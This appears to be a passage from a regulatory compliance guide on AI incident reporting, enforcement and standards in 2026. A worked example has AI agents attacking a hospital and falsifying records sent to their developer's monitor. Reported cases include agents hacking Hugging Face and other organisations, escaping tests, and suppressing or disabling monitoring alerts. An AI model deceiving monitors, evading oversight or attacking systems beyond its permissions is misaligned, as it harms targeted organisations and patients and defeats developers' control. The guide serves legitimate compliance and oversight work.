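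**Monday, 12:00.** The developer learns from its logs that its agents probably carried out the attack, so the Code's reporting periods begin. The developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach by noon on Saturday. If the hospital cannot restore its system, the attack may also count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which the developer must report by noon on Wednesday. Nobody knows yet whether the backups work, so the developer should plan for Wednesday.

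Neither American law clearly requires a report yet, although patients are in danger. In California, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

**At 5:00 on Tuesday**, investigators discover that the agents sent false activity records to the developer's monitoring system. This deception happened outside a test, so the incident probably fits SB 53's fourth category. The developer still has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but that would be hard to deny after its agents attacked a hospital and hid the evidence. Ambulances are still being turned away, so the 24-hour rule also applies.

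| Latest time to report | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, 5:00 | SB 53, imminent danger |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | Code, if the disruption is irreversible |
| Friday, 5:00 | RAISE Act, counting from Tuesday's discovery |
| Saturday, 12:00 | Code, cybersecurity breach |
| Wednesday of the third week, 5:00 | SB 53, ordinary report |

The developer doesn't have to explain why the agents attacked in any of these reports. The first report under the Code gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the developer doesn't know one of these details, it says so in the report. California's report is shorter and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

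The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Even after the hospital's system is restored, the incident remains unresolved until the developer has assessed and mitigated the related risks from its model. The developer must send a final report within 60 days of resolution, analyzing the root cause and including the inputs and outputs that led to the attack and any mitigations that failed. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm network act legal, suggests that the Commission's form should have a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A developer can avoid confusion by writing the report type at the top.

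Slightly different facts would change the reporting duties. If the agents had not falsified any records and no patient had come to harm, the developer would have to report to Brussels by Saturday but might not have to report to California or New York. If the agents had deceived the monitoring system without attacking anyone, the developer might have to report to California and New York but not under the AI Act.

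### What the companies reported in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later alleged in a complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, International Business Times reported. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems.

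Officials said the next day that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also filed a formal incident report about Hugging Face. It knew about the attack by 21 July, so the Code's five-day limit would have expired by 26 July.

OpenAI handled an earlier incident differently. In May, its agents used RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the site accepted no new users for four days from 12 May, and that its operators deleted over 500 malicious files. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement in September, when independent security researchers published their findings. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said it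 could not confirm this, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv noted that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly.

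OpenAI's apparent reading is easy to defend for the forum, which looks more like a nuisance than a serious harm. It is harder to defend for RubyGems if the researchers are right, because the agents would then have been attacking a service that many other companies' software depends on. Even for Hugging Face, lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

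In doubtful cases, a Signatory has good reason to report. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a regulator that hears about an incident from outside researchers is likely to trust the company less. But a report could give the regulator evidence for an investigation, and no public case has yet shown how far the Code's assurance will protect a company.

The Code's deadlines also give developers a reason not to look hard for incidents. Each deadline runs from when a developer learns of its model's involvement, so Anthropic could discover a January incident in August and still report it on time. A company that searches its logs carelessly may therefore avoid reporting duties that a more careful company would have. The duty to monitor is supposed to prevent this, so the AI Office has to check how thoroughly companies look for incidents as well as how quickly they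 report them.

The attacks on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations probably did not meet the injury or damage thresholds in California's SB 53, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack if its agents deceived the company to get round its controls. According to Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That behaviour fits the deception category better. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI reported any of this under SB 53, because the law keeps incident reports confidential. California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The RAISE Act was not yet in force.

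### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development or testing (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). He thought it a stretch to treat a model as having been put into service because it escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is a product law built on concepts such as "placing on the market", which are hard to apply to an unreleased model (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

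The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on providers of advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this view the July attack made the Act enforceable.

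These statements can be reconciled if the duties exist throughout development but the AI Office acts only after a model escapes. The Office could then demand an explanation, but it could not order a company to repair a weak test environment beforehand. Coverage would also depend on which company the model happened to attack. If that company had no European customers, the Act might not apply, even though the developer's safeguards would have been just as poor.

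The exemption is also narrower than it appears. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to its products. A developer that tests a model and also uses it to write commercial code may therefore be covered by the rules. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also agreed to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle. The exemption is most useful to a company that hasn't signed the Code and has used the model only for tests.

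Even some of the Act's supporters doubt the Commission's reading. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, said it did not apply to research, development or testing and called on the EU to close the gap, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). If a company challenges the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

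### The first formal requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of getting its new powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests that week. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the Office.

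The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Office asked how they:

- protect their models against theft by people or by AI, including the physical security of their buildings;
- give outside evaluators access, and respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- monitor how people use a model after release.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. According to Euronews, the Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient.

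The questions on training data and copyright went to companies that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq reported that this group included more than 30 companies. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies were questioned on safety and about twenty on copyright, which suggests that 30 was the total for the two groups combined.

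The Office titled each letter "Simple request for information", which a company could easily underestimate. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. If the Office asks how the example developer monitors misuse, the developer should be able to produce its monitoring procedures, alert logs and staffing records. Before the developer tells the Office that it reviews every alert within a day, someone should check that this is true, because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer even if its monitoring is adequate.

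### From a request to a fine

The AI Office has four main powers, and can make increasing use of them if a company's answers do not satisfy it:

1. **Request information.** If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which it can fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the information is insufficient, the Office can test the model itself. A company that obstructs the evaluation can also be fined.
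3. **Order measures.** The Commission can require a company to correct a violation or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the company withdraw or recall it.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the violation.

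A company that builds on another developer's model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken the Act, for example by withholding technical documentation. A well-supported complaint can also give the Office grounds for an inquiry.

These powers are more effective against a product than against a company's practices. Harshvardhan Pandit, the AI Accountability Lab researcher who helped devise the grades for training-content summaries, told Soares that a provider could respond to an order by shutting down the model and using a different one. If a badly isolated test environment caused the problem, the next model would face it too. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require mitigations, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the fault.

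The AI Office also needs enough people to use its powers. The Associated Press reported that it was adding 38 staff when enforcement began. A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit alone and 200 to implement the whole Act. Getting access to a model can also be slow. Boursorama reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, negotiated for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model. The American government had heavily restricted the model's release outside the United States.

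### Results by December 2026

The Commission said that several providers had complied with the requests, without naming them. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced any violations, mandatory measures or fines under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Three months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that the companies followed those rules.

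By early December, the AI Accountability Lab had found roughly twice as many training-content summaries as it had in August. The requests may have prompted some of the new ones, but developers also released new models in those months, and the Lab may have found older summaries it had missed.

California moved faster, with Attorney General Rob Bonta opening a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and serving OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. He said in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that developers were responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over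 incidents involving its AI models*.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks, and many such incidents can fall outside the narrow legal definitions.

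The state relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, which may suit the facts better than SB 53. SB 53's incident rules mostly require death, injury or enormous damage, whereas a nuisance claim can rest on a danger to the public. The state also does not have to show that OpenAI had put the model on the market, so that question, which divides lawyers in Europe, hardly matters in California. The state still has to prove its allegations in court. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December.

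## Keeping up with laws and guidance that change

A developer can fall out of compliance without changing anything it does. Legislators may amend a law, a regulator may interpret it differently, or a rule tied to current practice may get stricter as practice improves. Amendments come with a text and a date, but a new interpretation may appear only in a meeting report, and nobody announces when a testing method becomes outdated.

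### The EU's AI Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act less than a week before much of it was due to apply. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The dates moved because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

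The delay did not apply to developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office gained its power to fine them on 2 August 2026 as planned. A developer that stopped work on its training-content summary after seeing a headline about a delay to the AI Act would have risked a fine.

The Omnibus also added requirements for these companies. The AI Office now supervises most products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as the model itself. If a company ignores an order about one of these products, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

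Companies found the delay hard to plan for. In February, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reported that the proposed postponement would depend on whether standards were available, though the final law set fixed dates instead. The Commission had also just missed its deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, so a company preparing for August had to guess whether the rules covered it and when they would start.

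In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. In her view, the high-risk rules demand too much, and the EU gave itself more time without fixing them. The extra time will still be useful if the missing standards and guidelines arrive before December 2027.

### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

Governor Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. For the 98 days in between, the law on the books differed from the one companies would eventually have to follow. Two weeks after the first signing, National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) based its advice on the agreed version, which legislators had not yet passed. This was sensible because the duties would not start until 2027, but the advice relied on a political promise.

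New York's original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment dropped the cost test and adopted California's two groups, frontier developers and large frontier developers. It still differs from California's law through additions on incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and oversight, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists.

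More changes could come without another vote in the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the amended Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules as well as enforce them. Developers therefore need to track the department's proposals too.

### The Signatory Taskforce

In the EU, the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, does much of the work of interpreting the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Taskforce is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Office announced it at the start of February 2026, and it had met four times by 17 July. Its topics have included tier forecasts, marginal-risk clauses and web crawlers.

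Reports of these meetings can differ on what the AI Office expects of companies. At the July meeting, the Office discussed how data on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment after release. CADE reported that such data "could complement" tests done before release. Digital Magazin (2026) went further and told companies that one-off testing would no longer meet the Commission's expectations. The Code already required monitoring after release, but the Office did not say that every suggestion about how to do it was binding.

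The Taskforce cannot amend the Act or the Code. The Omnibus describes the Code as having "limited legal effect", and following the Code creates no presumption of compliance. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal implementing act. The Taskforce's discussions carry even less legal weight, but a Signatory would be unwise to ignore them, because the office that chairs the meetings also investigates companies. A Signatory that departs from a view the Office has published should write down why.

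Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, are not members of the Taskforce. Its discussions still matter to those that justify their own measures by comparing them with the Code.

The Commission also publishes longer guidance, such as its October 2026 report on risk responsibilities. The report interprets one commitment in the Code from its wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares the result with practice in other safety-critical industries. A Signatory that appointed a risk manager in 2025 could now use the report to check whether that person has enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report does not change the Code, but it gives the AI Office a more detailed basis for questions.

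Mätzler treats the August requests for information as evidence of what the Office expects from providers. A developer that did not receive a request can still practice answering the reported questions.

### Rules that move with practice

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the "state of the art", and the Code uses the same phrase for safety frameworks. The required standard can therefore rise without any change to the text.

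This probably happened in February 2026, when UK AISI announced its automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks. A developer that tested its safeguards in January using only prompts written by people may have been following good practice. By March, the same test would have been much weaker evidence, because developers knew a stronger kind of attack existed.

The Omnibus contains a similar moving standard. Under its ban on intimate images, a provider's safeguards count as adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A filter that was good enough in December 2026 could fall short a year later if other companies have developed much better ones.

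Technical progress can also make a rule easier to meet. In June 2026, the Commission published a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, and more than 180 organisations had signed it by August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The code calls for at least two layers of machine-readable marking where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026) explains that no single technique is currently reliable enough. If someone invents one that is, there will be no reason to add a second layer.

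Developers can protect themselves by keeping a dated record of which methods they considered before each release and why they chose the ones they used. Otherwise, a regulator investigating a January release may judge it by what people knew in March.

### Will Congress override the states?

In the United States, a federal law could also preempt, or displace, state AI laws on the same subject. Congress has repeatedly considered preemption without agreeing on it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

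President Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. On 11 December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed New York's amendment a week later.

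Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have since worked on three versions of a federal law:

| Version | Effect on state laws | Main federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of 4 June 2026 | Blocks laws specifically regulating model development for three years; leaves laws on use and deployment alone | Public frameworks from developers with revenue above $500 million; penalties of up to $1 million a day |
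| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), 23 July 2026 | Bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Covers developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November 2026 | Keeps state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would | Wider incident reporting; disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models |

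The June draft would have had the largest effect on compliance. According to a document from Trahan's office, it would preempt AB 2013, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling.

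A single set of national rules would spare developers from tracking dozens of legislatures. But if Congress blocks stricter state laws for three years and its own law turns out to be weak, nobody can fix it quickly. The November outline avoids that danger by setting a federal minimum, but it would leave in place much of the patchwork of state laws, which is the industry's main complaint.

The outline is far from becoming law. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte had not accepted the changes. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

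Developers should therefore keep complying with state law. Little of that work would be wasted if Congress acted, because the federal proposals use familiar thresholds and build on the same kind of safety framework. The documentation for AB 2013 is the most likely exception, but developers need most of the records behind it for the EU anyway.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A decree sets the compute threshold for its safety duties at 10^26 operations, as in the American states. Developers it covers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

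China does not appear to have a binding law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Official guidance covers dangers such as loss of control, but it is voluntary.

### A procedure for handling change

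A developer can manage all this with a register that has one row for each duty. A row for each law would be too broad, because one amendment may change a reporting deadline and leave everything else alone. Some rows for the example developer might look like this:

| Duty or development | Source and version | Status | Owner | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the training-content summary while training continues | Commission template, July 2025 | Binding | Head of data | Six-month deadline |
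| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Incident manager | New state rules |
| Test safeguards against current attacks | Code, July 2025 | Commitment by Signatories | Head of safety testing | New research, monthly |
| Use real-world data in risk assessments | Taskforce meeting, July 2026 | Regulator's view | Head of monitoring | Next meeting report |
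| Audit the use of AI to build AI | FRONTIER Act rewrite, November 2026 | Proposal | Policy lead | Full text of the bill |

The status column keeps staff from treating a proposal or a remark at a meeting as law. Each row also needs a link to the official text, because summaries can be wrong. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, dates the EU's adoption of the Omnibus to 29 May, while the Official Journal gives 8 July. Each row should have one named owner, and someone who does not report to that person should check the entry.

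The developer then writes one internal master framework that meets the strictest version of each requirement the laws share. If the Code requires measurable risk tiers and California accepts any reasonable thresholds, the master framework uses measurable tiers. Requirements that differ in kind go into regional annexes. The EU annex covers harmful manipulation, for example, and the California annex explains how the developer uses national and international standards.

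A developer should keep its master framework internal, because California can enforce whatever the developer publishes as its framework there. The developer can publish a shorter version and keep a table showing where each law's requirements appear. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, two days before EU enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety work lined up with the Code.

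Version control means recording which version of each rule someone used to check a document. In 2029, an investigator may ask why the company released a model in 2026, and the answer will depend on the rules in force in 2026. The Omnibus gives the AI Office five years to act on violations involving the products it supervises, so old versions may still matter years later. Before approving an edit to a document, staff should also check whether it starts a legal deadline for publishing the new text or sending it to a regulator.

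An annual review would miss most of the changes described above. The owner of a row should also review it when:

- a legislature passes an amendment, or a regulator publishes guidance or a meeting report;
- researchers publish a better attack or test;
- a serious incident happens at any developer;
- the forecast compute for a model comes within 30% of a threshold;
- forecast revenue passes $400 million, which leaves time to prepare before it reaches $500 million;
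- the company enters a new country or starts using a model internally for new kinds of work.

### One changed definition, several documents

The example developer's planned successor model will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, or about 67 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. At $1.40 per chip-hour, the computing will cost about $94 million, which is just below the original RAISE Act's cost threshold. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the same model would have cost $101 million and the original Act would have covered it.

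In December 2025, the lawyers record the model as not covered but add that legislators have agreed to change the definition. When Hochul signs the amendment in March, the owner of that row starts a review. The company expects revenue of $420 million in 2026, so it will be a frontier developer, but not a large one, when the law takes effect in January 2027.

| Document | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
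|---|---|---|
| Register | Not covered, because the computing cost is below $100 million | Covered from January 2027; the stricter duties apply if the previous year's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Compute forecast | Operations and cost both matter for New York | Only operations matter |
| Revenue forecast | Used for California | Used for California and New York |
| New York annex | None | Basic facts about each model; critical incident reports |
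| Incident plan | EU and California deadlines | Adds New York's 72 hours and a contact at the state |
| Master framework | Already meets the Code | No change |

The owner also searches the company's other documents for the old definition. If a launch checklist still lists $100 million in computing costs as the threshold for New York's law, product managers could release the model without the required report. Linking to the register is safer than copying the definition into the checklist.

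Suppose revenue then rises to $560 million in 2027. On 1 January 2028, the company becomes a large frontier developer in both states and needs a public framework. It already has a framework for the EU, but has to decide how much to publish and which promises it is willing to have enforced. Waiting for the final accounts would leave too little time for these decisions, so the review trigger uses forecasts.

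### Flexible rules or predictable ones

The best argument for flexible rules is that fixed ones go out of date quickly. The EU wrote its 10^25 threshold into law in 2024, and by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update. If a legislature had listed approved safety tests in 2024, it would have left out many of the attacks that now matter most, and companies could have trained their models to pass the listed tests. Statutes are also slow to correct. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the corrected version will take effect about eighteen months later.

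On the other hand, a company cannot plan for a test that nobody has described. It may spend months on an evaluation, then learn during an investigation that the regulator expected a different one. Large developers can hire people to follow the research and attend Taskforce meetings, while a small company may have one lawyer. Flexible standards can also give the leading developers too much influence. If "state of the art" came to mean whatever they usually do, they could lower the standard by all doing less.

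The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of rule. A company needs to know in advance whether a law covers it, when a report is due and who should receive it. Legislators should set fixed rules for these matters and change them rarely, with plenty of notice. Test methods need to change because attackers' methods will change, even if the law still refers to those of 2025. A flexible standard for testing is worth the uncertainty, provided that regulators judge a test by what was known when the developer ran it.

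The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would come by about July 2027. Two years is reasonable for definitions and deadlines but far too long for test methods. UK AISI, for example, announced its jailbreak technique only seven months after the Code came out. The Office can act sooner by issuing guidance or proposing a faster way to update the Code.

The Office will invite Signatories to sign each new version of the Code rather than binding them to it automatically, and they can withdraw at any time. This protects companies from unexpected commitments, but it also gives them leverage, because the Office may soften an update to keep a major developer from leaving. After the Code came out in 2025, the Office said it would not necessarily treat Signatories as breaking their commitments if they needed time to implement them. The same allowance after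 each update, with a fixed end date, would give companies time to adapt without letting them delay indefinitely.

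## Using international technical standards that are still being written

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools". Most frontier risks have no agreed protocols or tools yet. The example developer designed its own test of its biology safeguards, in which each tester spent a 40-hour week attacking them, so the AI Office has to judge the design of the test as well as its result.

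A technical standard would settle the test's design in advance. It could specify what training the testers need, how long they have to attempt attacks, what counts as a successful attack and how to calculate the upper limit on the failure rate. An inspector could then compare the developer's records with the standard line by line.

A standard is less likely to settle how much risk is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems without defining it, and that European standards typically leave out such value judgements. A standard might therefore specify how a developer can show that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of success, but not whether 5% is low enough.

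### How Europe writes its standards

The AI Act's standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. The Commission first requested standards for the Act in May 2023. The committee drafts each standard, puts it out for comment in a public enquiry and holds a formal vote, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard has legal effect only from that point.

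The work has run well past its original 2025 target. In 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, reported that the committees had struggled to agree on what each standard should cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed drafts that do well in the enquiry. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says comments on those drafts will be dealt with in the next version. A standard could therefore take effect with flaws that reviewers already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the faster procedure, which also gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, could undermine consensus.

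The first finished standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, the first such citation for the AI Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The citation came about three and a half years after the original request. The Commission had asked for standards in ten areas, and those for the other nine, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, were still pending.

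None of the ten areas covers the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's request concerns only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Even within that field, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that the planned work on robustness leaves generative and general-purpose models largely uncovered. If the example developer sold a hiring tool built on its model, it could use EN 18286 for the tool, but the standard would not help it comply with Article 55. The Commission does not appear to have requested a standard that would. If it requested one in January 2027, and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the standard would be cited around the middle of 2030.

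### Why the Code does not create a presumption

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a model that conforms to a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the developer broke the law. Article 40 expressly includes general-purpose models, so their developers will be able to use the presumption once a suitable standard exists.

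The Code of Practice has a weaker effect, although some commentators wrongly credit it with the presumption. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow developers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but they grant the presumption only for harmonised standards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the Code adequately covers the duties in both articles, which may explain the confusion. The Commission and the Board assessed the document, not how any company applies it.

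Under the Code, if the AI Office doubts that the example developer's 149 failed attack campaigns were enough, the developer has to defend that number, the testers it hired and the hours it gave them. If a harmonised standard called for 149 such campaigns, the developer would only have to prove that it had run them properly. The Office could still challenge the developer, but it would need evidence that the model fell short of the Act even though the developer had met the standard.

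The other way to get a presumption of conformity is to follow "common specifications," which Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission write if the standards bodies fail to deliver. These can also cover general-purpose models. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards for high-risk systems proved inadequate.

### What developers can use now

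Several other instruments already exist. None of them creates a presumption under the AI Act.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits | Test methods and pass marks for a model | Certification bodies |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A process for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks | Required tests; acceptable levels of risk | Nobody; it is voluntary |
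| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | Twelve risks of generative AI, with suggested actions for each | Same as the framework; loss of control is not one of the twelve | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Developers' public answers to a shared set of questions on risk, security and governance | Tests of the models | Nobody; the OECD publishes the answers |
| Joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes (since 2024) | How different institutes measure the same model | Approval of models; binding methods | The institutes taking part |

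NIST is the American government's standards institute. Its generative AI profile is a useful checklist because the risks it lists include help with chemical and biological weapons, but a developer that relied on it alone would miss one of the Code's four named risks. The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Every company answers the same questions, so readers can see where one gives less detail than its competitors, but they cannot tell whether the answers are true.

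The network of institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, does the work closest to what frontier developers need. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents. These exercises can show why two laboratories got different results, and a future standard would have to remove the causes of those differences.

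### What a management certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only instrument in the table that leads to a certificate, so companies are likely to cite it as proof of safety. Before awarding the certificate, an auditor checks that the organisation has set up the required processes and follows them, but does not test whether the model can be made to help with a biological weapon.

Suppose two certified developers each have a written procedure for testing safeguards before a release. One makes 50 independent attack attempts and the other makes 5,000. Neither finds a successful attack, and both file the results and discuss them at a management meeting. The 50 attempts rule out only a success rate above about 6%, while the 5,000 rule out anything above about 0.06%. Both followed their procedures, so both can keep their certificates. A company can also release several models under one certificate,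 which it can hold for three years with yearly checks.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between managing an organisation and assessing a product, and concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable even for the Act's duty to have a quality management system, because the standard and the Act have different aims and define "risk" differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include its profits or reputation, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm.

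A certificate is still useful because an auditor can check, without testing the model, whether a company has a system for recording test results and correcting faults. A company without such a system will probably repeat its mistakes. EN 18286 fits the AI Act better, but it is also a management standard, so following it would not show that a filter works.

### Describing standards in a California framework

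SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to explain in its public framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law does not name a standard or require certification.

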